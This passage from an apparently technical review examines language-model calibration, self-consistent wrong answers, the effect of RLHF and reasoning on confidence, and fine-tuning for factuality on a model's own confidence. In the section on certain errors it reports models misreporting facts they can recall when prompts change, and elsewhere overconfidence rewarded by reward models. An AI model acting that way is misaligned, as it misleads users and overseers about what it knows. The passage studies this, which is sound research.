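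In 77% of runs, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on one option, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of runs, and 36% of those answers were wrong. A high-agreement wrong answer therefore won the vote in about 37% of GPT-4.1's runs and 22% of mini's. Yet overall accuracy under majority voting was similar, at 48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini. When participants asked mini to reason step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

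Part of this agreement comes from the letters assigned to the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although the drops are uncertain with so few questions. Some of the questions also seem to have ambiguous or wrong answer keys, and with only four options, wrong answers coincide more often than they would in free text. The participants did not record which version of each model they used, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than mini did at equal accuracy.

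A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. That error rate calls for caution, because the model's majority answer was right on only 58% of the questions. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, gets at least half of its samples right on about two thirds of the full benchmark when it reasons first. Opus 4.7 should do at least as well, so the choice of questions, the prompts or the answer keys may explain some of the errors.

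The figure for Qwen3-8B comes from Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, which tests what reasoning does to a model's errors. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They usually differ from other models in their training too, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Qwen3 avoids this problem because a user can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion versions both ways on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice problems, with eight samples per problem. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *n<sub>a</sub>* of them give the answer *a*, this is

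$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if five samples are wrong, three giving 12 and two giving 15, then C = (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4.

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. A model gets fewer problems wrong when it reasons, and the ones it still gets wrong may be unusual, so Althoubi also compared only the problems that the model got wrong both with and without reasoning. The result held in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

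But reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The remaining errors were more concentrated, and weak evidence suggests that voting corrects fewer of them. When only a minority of samples were right, the right answer still won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Althoubi withdrew a measure of how often all eight samples were wrong because it depended too heavily on each model's accuracy. He also did not test recalled facts, so his results do not show whether the trend in Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors continues in reasoning models.

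The level of agreement also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.92 for the smaller Qwen3 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off. On the other four sets, the figures were lower, at 0.81 and 0.87. Token probability was less dependable. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to predict correctness, a more probable answer token counted towards the smaller model's answer being right with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. He suggests that the chain of thought has already committed the model to an answer by the time it writes one, so the probability mostly measures that commitment. For a developer who rewards confidence, the same signal can therefore count for or against an answer, depending on whether the model reasons first.

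Evidence from medicine also counts against using consistency to judge where a model is right. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept. After controlling for scores on a medical knowledge test, more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model was vulnerable on that concept.

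### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

A unanimous wrong answer does not necessarily reflect a false belief, because the same model may answer correctly when asked differently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) looked for such errors on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. To test whether a model knew an answer, both papers showed it three example questions with answers, then asked the target question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six attempts matched the answer key exactly.

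In *HACK*, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters attempted each question six times, and only 3% to 5% of questions produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The models got all six attempts right on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and none right on about 30%. On Natural Questions, they got all six right on about a third and none right on more than 60%. Sharpening can only raise accuracy on questions a model sometimes gets right, so at this temperature it could add at most about five percentage points on these questions. Sampling at a higher temperature would produce mixed answers on more questions, but it would also lower the accuracy from which sharpening starts.

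Both papers then asked the known questions again in a different way. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used a message from a child who needs help with a school project and a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* added instructions to be truthful and more ordinary requests for help. Across *HACK*'s prompts, 4% to 14% of the known answers became wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

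Both studies then asked how many of these errors were highly certain. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that token and the runner-up, and semantic entropy, where a low value means high certainty. For each measure they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes when used to tell right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\,\big(\text{wrong answers with certainty above } t \;+\; \text{right answers with certainty below } t\big)$$

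The threshold for certainty was computed on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Right answers are far more common in practice, so using the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as certain. Even with this stricter choice, 10% to 40% of the errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and 9% to 43% of those in *HACK* were above the threshold.

These percentages are of a small group, because the everyday prompts in *HACK* turned between 4% and 11% of known answers into errors for the three base models. Highly certain errors therefore affected at most about 5% of the questions the models could answer. Errors counted as "certain" can also have fairly low probabilities, and one example in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* has a first-token probability of only 0.31. Some of the errors also appear to be correct answers missing from the answer key. For a question about the measure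 of the number of different species in an area, the key gives "biodiversity", but the model's answer, "species richness", is better. Another question was who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, and the model named the actress from the 2018 remake. These are two out of six examples, although Simhi and colleagues found only one mislabelled answer among the 40 they checked by hand for *HACK*.

Still, the high-certainty errors do not seem to be just noise. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, 28% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either the child prompt or the student prompt did so under both. Random groups of errors of the same size overlapped by about 5%. Simhi and colleagues also tested the distinction between having the knowledge and lacking it by shifting the models' activations in the direction that separates their right answers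 from their wrong ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. Most errors of both kinds remained, so the test supports the distinction but does not prove that every error was classified correctly.

When a model's answer changes from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, the model is misreporting something it can recall. A developer could in principle fix this without an answer key by asking the question in neutral terms and training the model to give the same answer under other prompts. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* deliberately leaves out false beliefs, where neutral questions also produce the wrong answer. Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors probably include many false beliefs, but some may be known facts that their prompt failed to bring out. A researcher would have to ask each question in many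 forms to tell false beliefs from known facts.

### Where the errors might come from

Models may learn false beliefs from popular misconceptions in their training text. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the TruthfulQA benchmark to test for this. It has 817 questions on topics where misconceptions are common, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Lin, Hilton and Evans argued that a model that was better at imitating human text would also repeat more human errors.

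TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its makers dropped many draft questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which biased the test against that model. In 2025, Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option in the original multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without using the question. The questions have also been public for years, so a newer model may have learned the answers from discussions of the test. The benchmark scores individual answers, so it does not measure how often a model repeats a misconception across many samples.

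Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training text and biases from later fine-tuning as causes of self-consistent errors, but they leave the question open. If popular misconceptions were the main cause, different models should often make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two models' errors on SciQ and TriviaQA, while Ding found more overlap than chance would predict on GPQA. Low overlap does not rule out this explanation, since a stronger model may have learned the correct answer as well as the popular mistake. Althoubi's experiment is the kind of controlled test that Tan and colleagues asked for, but it isolates the effect of reasoning on mathematics and multiple-choice problems, so it cannot explain why a model recalls a false fact.

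A researcher could ask a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample before fine-tuning, fine-tuning did not create the error. If the model's training text is public, the researcher could also count how often that text pairs the question's subject with the wrong answer and how often with the right one.

The most convincing test would be to train small models on text about invented facts, varying how often the text states each fact correctly and how often it states a particular falsehood. If misconceptions cause self-consistent errors, these errors should become more common as the falsehood's share of the mentions grows. The text should also omit some facts, because a model could make consistent errors without ever having read the falsehood. For example, a model that has never read about a country's capital might name the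 country's largest city every time, since that is a good guess for most countries.

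## Whether confidence still tracks correctness after RLHF

A developer who trains a model on its own confidence assumes that the model's confident answers are usually right. The best-known evidence for this comes from pretrained models, but most models in use have also gone through post-training, such as RLHF, which can change a model's confidence without changing its knowledge.

### Calibration and discrimination

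The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts answers by confidence, splits them into groups called bins, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Take ten invented answers in two bins:

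| Bin | Confidence in each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.99 (right), 0.97 (right), 0.95 (wrong), 0.93 (right), 0.91 (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Bottom five | 0.80 (right), 0.75 (wrong), 0.70 (wrong), 0.65 (right), 0.60 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.325. This model overstates its chance of being right by about a third.

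Discrimination is separate from calibration. Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.72. Replacing every confidence *c* with 0.8*c* − 0.16 lowers the bin averages to 0.60 and 0.40, which match the accuracies, so the ECE drops to zero. The AUROC is still 0.72 because the answers stay in the same order. A model can also have perfect calibration and no discrimination. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence.

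How much overconfidence matters therefore depends on the training method. A DPO pair built from confidence depends only on which of two answers to the same question the model favours, so raising all its confidences without changing their order does not change the pair. If a developer instead keeps every answer above 90% confidence, overconfidence can push more answers past the threshold. Both methods suffer when the model's confidence is poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

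### Before and after RLHF

Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They labeled the answer options with letters and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

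"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also looks briefly at models after RLHF, which seemed miscalibrated. Temperature scaling, which recomputes the option probabilities at a different temperature, removed most of the problem. At the temperature used, 2.5, a probability of 0.95 on a two-option question becomes 0.76. Since adjusting a single number corrected most of the miscalibration, RLHF had probably made these models' probabilities more extreme without changing their order much.

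OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, a plot of accuracy against confidence on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4's confidence generally matched its accuracy before post-training, but its calibration was significantly worse afterwards. The model does not seem to have lost knowledge, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. Post-training also greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, although OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained the test's questions. RLHF may therefore have made GPT-4's answers more truthful while making its confidence a worse guide to which ones were true.

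### Asking a model how sure it is

Tian and colleagues tried asking post-trained models to state a probability along with their answer. They compared this with the share of ten samples that agreed on the most common answer, which is the quantity that a majority vote relies on. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4:

| Questions | Share of ten samples | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
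|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

In the last column, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers took the most probable one. Considering alternatives helped a lot on the two harder sets. The pattern was similar for GPT-3.5. But on SciQ, stated confidence in a single guess had a larger error than sample agreement for both Claude models (0.265 against 0.216 for Claude 1, and 0.204 against 0.181 for Claude 2).

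Stated confidence mainly corrected how high the model's confidence was overall, and did less to improve how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by computing accuracy on the model's most confident answers, then averaging it as they included less confident ones. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.950 using agreement among sampled answers and 0.937 using stated confidence in a single guess. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence ranked answers better, scoring 0.622 against 0.462 for sample agreement.

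The results for sample agreement are the worrying ones for self-training. On TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, GPT-4's agreement with itself differed from its accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling helped only partly, reducing the calibration error on SciQ from 0.219 to 0.165. One reason may be that ten matching samples give an estimated probability of exactly 1, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged.

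### What newer studies add

In the largest recent comparison, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple ran more than 650 evaluations of models from several families. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Small models did about as well as large ones, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' tests. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

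Comparing different models can mislead, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared versions of a single model, Mistral 7B, from successive stages of training. The pretrained version and the version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than the version then trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the kind of post-training matters, and that teaching a model to follow instructions doesn't necessarily ruin its calibration.

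Reasoning can instead make models underconfident. When pretrained models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers. Rewarding the most common answer would therefore move their confidence closer to their accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on a harder set based on competition problems.

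Reinforcement learning on mathematics with an answer key also tends to raise confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that every model it covers was overconfident before such training, with an ECE above 0.3, and that training made this worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that methods in the style of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also damage discrimination. These methods sample several answers to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. The paper attributes the damage to discrimination to the fact that the size of each update depends only on the rewards, not on the model's confidence.

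Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found less damage. Working at Amazon, they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, in three ways on the same data. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and measured the probability of "yes", a close relative of P(True). The averages over seven tests were:

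| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues claim in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but both lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), and only DPO reduced the AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which closes part of the gap between confidence and accuracy without any change in confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the first round. Supervised fine-tuning worked much better, but it used correct answers, which are outside information.

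In their tests of five open models, every model had its highest ECE, between 0.18 and 0.41, on TriviaQA without access to documents, where it had to recall facts. Yet the AUROC on the same questions was between 0.75 and 0.86. On recalled facts, then, the models' judgments of their own answers ranked true answers above false ones fairly well but gave a poor estimate of how many were true.

Older RLHF results are also more mixed than their summary suggests. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They concluded that PPO worsened calibration. But for Llama 3 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six question sets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.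 For Mistral 7B answering directly, the ECE rose on five of the six sets, though by less than 0.02 each time.

A lower ECE does not mean that confidence has become informative. On school mathematics with reasoning, PPO raised Llama's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and cut its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257, but its AUROC was 0.51 before and 0.52 after, barely above chance. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If that was the case here, average confidence went from 98.5% to 99.6%, and ECE fell because Llama got more problems right while its confidence stayed near 100% on almost all of them.

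### Why post-training changes confidence

One explanation for overconfidence after RLHF is that people who compare answers prefer those that sound sure, and reward models learn this preference. Leng and colleagues tested reward models by attaching a high or a low confidence score to identical answers. The models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high score, even for answers that the preference data had marked as worse. They then trained a reward model to favor high confidence only on the better answers. With the same training prompts, this corrected model cut Llama's expected calibration error on SciQ from 0.096 to 0.027. This is good evidence that the bias affects stated confidence, because the reward model was the main thing that changed.

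The evidence on wording is less clear. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports scores from a reward model built by the open-source project OpenAssistant. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The model strongly penalised hedging, but it also scored plain statements above emphatic ones. People relied on plain statements 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89%, and hedged ones about 10%. These figures are weak evidence of what raters reward, though, because relying on an answer is different from rating it highly. A better test would ask raters to compare answers that differ only in how sure they sound.

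A preference for assured wording would not by itself explain why token probabilities change. For that, the likelier cause is the objective of reinforcement learning. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Pretraining in effect grades a model by the logarithmic score, so if the model gives A probability *p*, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

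which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p)$$

which is highest at *p* = 1. The first objective favours honest probabilities, while the second favours always giving the likelier answer. Nakkiran and colleagues develop the first half of this into a theory. If a pretrained model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, a simple adjustment would improve its predictions, and pretraining should already have found it. They stress that reinforcement learning offers no such guarantee but does not rule out calibration either.

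Xie and colleagues found that only 6% of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. They had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

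Concentration can also make a ranking too hard to detect in practice, even when the order is preserved. In the formula for majority voting, each full update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor, so a leading answer with a larger share still ranks above one with a smaller share. But with β = 1, five full updates take shares of 0.60 and 0.90 to 0.996 and 0.999. Ten samples would usually be unanimous in both cases, so the developer could no longer use them to tell which answer started with the smaller share.

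Scoring rules may contribute too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 20% chance of being right raises the expected score. This explains why developers might end up with models that guess, but it does not show that the models' internal probabilities are wrong. The overview also cites a finding directly relevant to P(True), that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

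### When confidence chooses the training labels

Suppose a developer asks a model many questions and keeps 1,000 answers with confidence above 90% to use as pseudo-labels. Their average confidence is 95%. If that confidence is accurate, 50 of the labels are false. If only 70% of the answers are correct, 300 are false, but the developer sees the same confidence scores.

Real models differ by even more. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Of the labels that passed the same filter, about 7% would therefore be false if they came from GPT-4 and 45% if they came from GPT-3.5.

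Xie and colleagues' figures allow a similar estimate for Qwen3-4B, a newer model. About 69% of its TriviaQA answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 54% of all its answers were right. At least 22% of the high-confidence answers were therefore wrong, even if every right answer was among them.

A developer's ability to repair this depends on discrimination. Suppose that, of the 1,000 answers with 70% accuracy, 400 are right 95% of the time and 600 are right about 53% of the time. If the 400 have the highest confidence, a stricter threshold can select only them, leaving 20 false labels. If confidence does not separate the two groups, a smaller selection will still be about 30% false. The developer also has to know the accuracy above the stricter threshold to choose it, which normally takes some labelled answers. Temperature scaling requires labelled answers too, though perhaps not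 many, since it fits a single number.

Nakkiran and colleagues partly address this with a theory that a pretrained model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. A developer can test for this ability without an answer key. Among pretrained Qwen2.5 models tested on school mathematics, those that learned to predict their answer distributions well also tended to be better calibrated. The theory does not cover models after reinforcement learning, so a developer without labels may do better to use confidence estimates from the pretrained model than from the finished one.

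Training on a well-calibrated signal can work nearly as well as training on the correct answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics using a calibrated judge that never saw the reference answers. This method matched training on the answer key overall, but fell behind when the training problems were ones the starting model mostly failed. Calibrating a judge usually takes labelled data, so the result may not carry over to signals that a model derives entirely from itself.

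Even perfect calibration is only an average over some set of questions. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 labels are on ordinary topics and right 98% of the time, while 100 are on popular misconceptions and right 68% of the time. Overall accuracy is 95%, so 95% confidence is accurate for the whole set, but 32 of the 100 labels on misconceptions are false. The gap between GPT-4's calibration errors on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA suggests that real models have this problem. A developer who checks calibration only on general trivia would miss it and train the model on its own misconceptions as facts.

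## Fine-tuning for factual accuracy on the model's own confidence

Since 2023, several groups have trained models to write more accurately by using a model's confidence in place of a fact-checker. The approach comes from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with *Just Ask for Calibration*. Tian and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Their experiment is still useful because it compares confidence with Wikipedia as the source of the training signal, with most other things held the same.

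### How confidence becomes a preference

A biography contains many claims, so a developer cannot take a majority vote over whole biographies. Tian and colleagues break each text into questions instead:

1. Sample several texts for each prompt, either ten short biographies of a person or six short answers to a medical question.
2. Have GPT-3.5 list the separate claims in each text, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
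3. Have GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" (A vaguer question, such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", might get "basketball" half the time and make the model look unsure.)
4. Have Llama 1 answer each question 20 times, and group the answers that match.
5. Score each question by how well the answers agree, and average the scores over the whole text.
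6. For every two texts from the same prompt, mark the one with the higher score as better, drop ties, and train on the pairs with DPO.

They tried two formulas for step 5. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*, the formulas are

$$\text{maximum confidence} = \max_i p_i \qquad\qquad \text{expected confidence} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If 14 of the 20 answers give Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1955 and six give 1953, the two possible scores are 0.7, the share of the most common answer, and 0.58, the average share across all 20 answers. For a calibrated model, 0.7 is the expected accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and 0.58 is the expected accuracy of sampling an answer. Tian and colleagues assume that the model is calibrated, which is more plausible for the pretrained model they took the confidence from than it would be after RLHF.

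Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that neither formula depends on what the text claimed. A biography that gives 1953 leads to the same question as one that gives 1955, so both get the same score. The preference pairs therefore teach the model to write about things on which its answers agree, but don't directly teach it to write 1955 instead of 1953.

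### Confidence compared with Wikipedia

For the comparison, Tian and colleagues scored the same texts with FActScore, which uses a small fact-checking model to estimate the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. They tested the trained models on 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were not in the training data. These are the average numbers of right and wrong claims per text, using maximum confidence:

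| Model and task | Before DPO | Trained on confidence | Trained on Wikipedia scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.5 right, 6.5 wrong | 9.7 right, 2.4 wrong | 14.5 right, 3.7 wrong |
| Llama 2, biographies | 13.5 right, 6.5 wrong | 11.7 right, 3.5 wrong | 19.3 right, 2.8 wrong |
| Llama 1, medical | 10.0 right, 6.9 wrong | 11.5 right, 5.6 wrong | 12.6 right, 4.2 wrong |
| Llama 2, medical | 10.7 right, 6.2 wrong | 12.9 right, 5.3 wrong | 13.3 right, 3.0 wrong |

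Training Llama 1 on its own confidence removed 63% of the errors in its biographies, but also 28% of the correct claims. Precision, the share of stated claims that are right, does not reflect this loss. By that measure, confidence (82%) and Wikipedia (81%) look about equally good as training signals, but the model trained on confidence gave a third fewer correct facts than the one trained with Wikipedia.

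The medical answers are better evidence for the method. Both models stated more correct claims and fewer wrong ones, even though no fact-checker had scored the training texts. But this result may not be very stable. In the 2023 preprint by Tian and colleagues, which tested only 50 conditions, training on confidence raised Llama 1's correct medical claims from 10.8 to 12.3 but also its errors from 6.3 to 6.9. In the published paper, Llama 2's chat version, which had already been through RLHF, also increased in both, from 9.6 to 12.6 correct medical claims and from 6.7 to 7.2 errors.

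The table may overstate the advantage of training on Wikipedia scores, since those models were trained and graded with the same metric, FActScore. Human raters also checked Llama 1's claims for the preprint and found that training on Wikipedia scores had raised its accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. This confirmed the gain, but the raters did not check the models trained on confidence.

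The confidence signal also depended partly on other models. Llama 2 learned from texts and confidence scores from Llama 1, and GPT-3.5 wrote the questions for both. Tian and colleagues tried a version for Llama 1 without GPT-3.5. It picks out names and other short phrases in the text and has the model fill them in again. On biographies, errors fell from 6.5 to 4.7 and correct claims from 13.5 to 12.2. On medical questions almost nothing changed, so the medical gains seen with GPT-3.5 depended heavily on well-phrased questions.

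### Asking the model whether its claims are true

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, follow most of the same steps but score the claim itself with P(True), the model's own judgment of whether the claim is true. They use the highest-scoring texts as the preferred ones for DPO. They also used seven-billion-parameter Llama models, so their figures are historical too.

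The researchers found that P(True) was overconfident and added a training step to improve it. The model answered about 50,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-Bench several times each, and a separate language model compared its answers with reference answers. The researchers then trained the original model to judge the matching answers true and the others false. The reference answers are external knowledge, although the paper presents the method as needing none. Only the versions without this step get their truth signal from the model itself.

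The difference shows up on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Training signal | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.4% | 88.2% | 39.0% |
| Largest group of equivalent answers | 44.4% | 97.8% | 42.3% |
| P(True) | 44.5% | 94.9% | 41.1% |
| P(True), improved with reference answers | 55.1% | 98.1% | 53.4% |

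TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative. Training Llama 2 on P(True) reduced the share of such answers from about 11% to about 3%. Answers that were both truthful and informative rose by two percentage points, while false answers rose from 49.6% to 55.5%. On balance, the model mostly replaced evasive answers with false ones. Training on the largest group of answers had a similar effect.

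On the original LLaMA, P(True) instead raised truthfulness from 30.4% to 42.9%. But Zhang and colleagues took the 30.4% figure from earlier papers, so the two numbers may come from different conditions. They ran the Llama 2 comparison themselves.

P(True) contained almost no information about which of Llama 2's beliefs were misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, it ranked a right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% of the time, compared with 80% on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The step with reference answers raised these figures to 59% and 85%.

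Training on P(True) raised Llama 2's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 28.9% to 43.2%, which seems to point the other way. This score measures how often the model gives the truthful option a higher probability than the others (Zhang, 2025, *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*). Simple rules can often pick the right option without using the question, so the gain may come partly from a preference for a certain style of answer. The model's written answers are better evidence of what it would tell a user.

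On biographies, P(True) made little difference. Llama 2's right claims fell from 8.8 to 8.5, and its wrong claims fell from 12.7 to 11.2. With the improved judge, it made 12.1 right claims and 14.4 wrong ones, so precision rose from 41% to 47% even though errors also rose.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the method of Tian and colleagues on the original LLaMA and got the opposite effect on length. Correct claims rose from 7.7 to 11.0 and wrong ones from 16.9 to 21.3, while precision stayed at 31%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they used too few training prompts. Whether training on confidence makes a model say more or less seems to depend on details of the setup.

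### Newer methods and the amount of detail

Chen and colleagues do without GPT-3.5. Their method samples 30 answers to each prompt, treats each sentence as a claim, and groups similar sentences with a small model that compares meanings. A sentence earns its answer one point if at least one other sentence resembles it and costs a point if none does. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a DPO pair. Chen and colleagues trained on about 2,100 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, and tested on other LongFact prompts and on biographies. Multiplying their precision figures by the average number of claims gives rough counts:

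| Model and test | Precision | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 79.8% → 82.1% | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9% → 58.0% | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0% → 84.6% | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% → 51.8% | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |

The same training made Llama 3's answers longer and Phi-3's shorter. Phi-3 wrote three one-off sentences for every repeated one, compared with 1.8 for Llama 3. Since each one-off sentence lowers an answer's score by a point, Phi-3's best-scoring answers tended to be the short ones. Phi-3's precision improved much more, but its LongFact answers each contained about ten fewer correct facts after training, while Llama 3's contained about 20 more.

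Chen and colleagues report that their method had higher precision than FactAlign, which trains on claims checked against Wikipedia, in three of four comparisons. For Phi-3 on LongFact, precision was 84.6% with their method and 81.2% with FactAlign, but the FactAlign model stated about 92 correct claims per answer, compared with 60 for theirs. FactAlign also uses a different training algorithm, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the two signals than the one by Tian and colleagues.

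A second round of the same training can raise a model's consistency score while making its output less accurate. The average consistency score of Phi-3's biographies rose from −5.6 to 1.3 in the first round and to 2.3 in the second. Precision rose from 42.9% to 51.8% and then fell to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

The loss of detail can be severe. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu trained Qwen2.5-14B on P(True) as a baseline for their own method. On LongFact, precision rose from 0.685 to 0.718, but recall, the number of supported claims as a share of a target of 64, fell from 0.614 to 0.232. A reward that averages over claims gives the model no reason to include a fact it is only fairly sure of.

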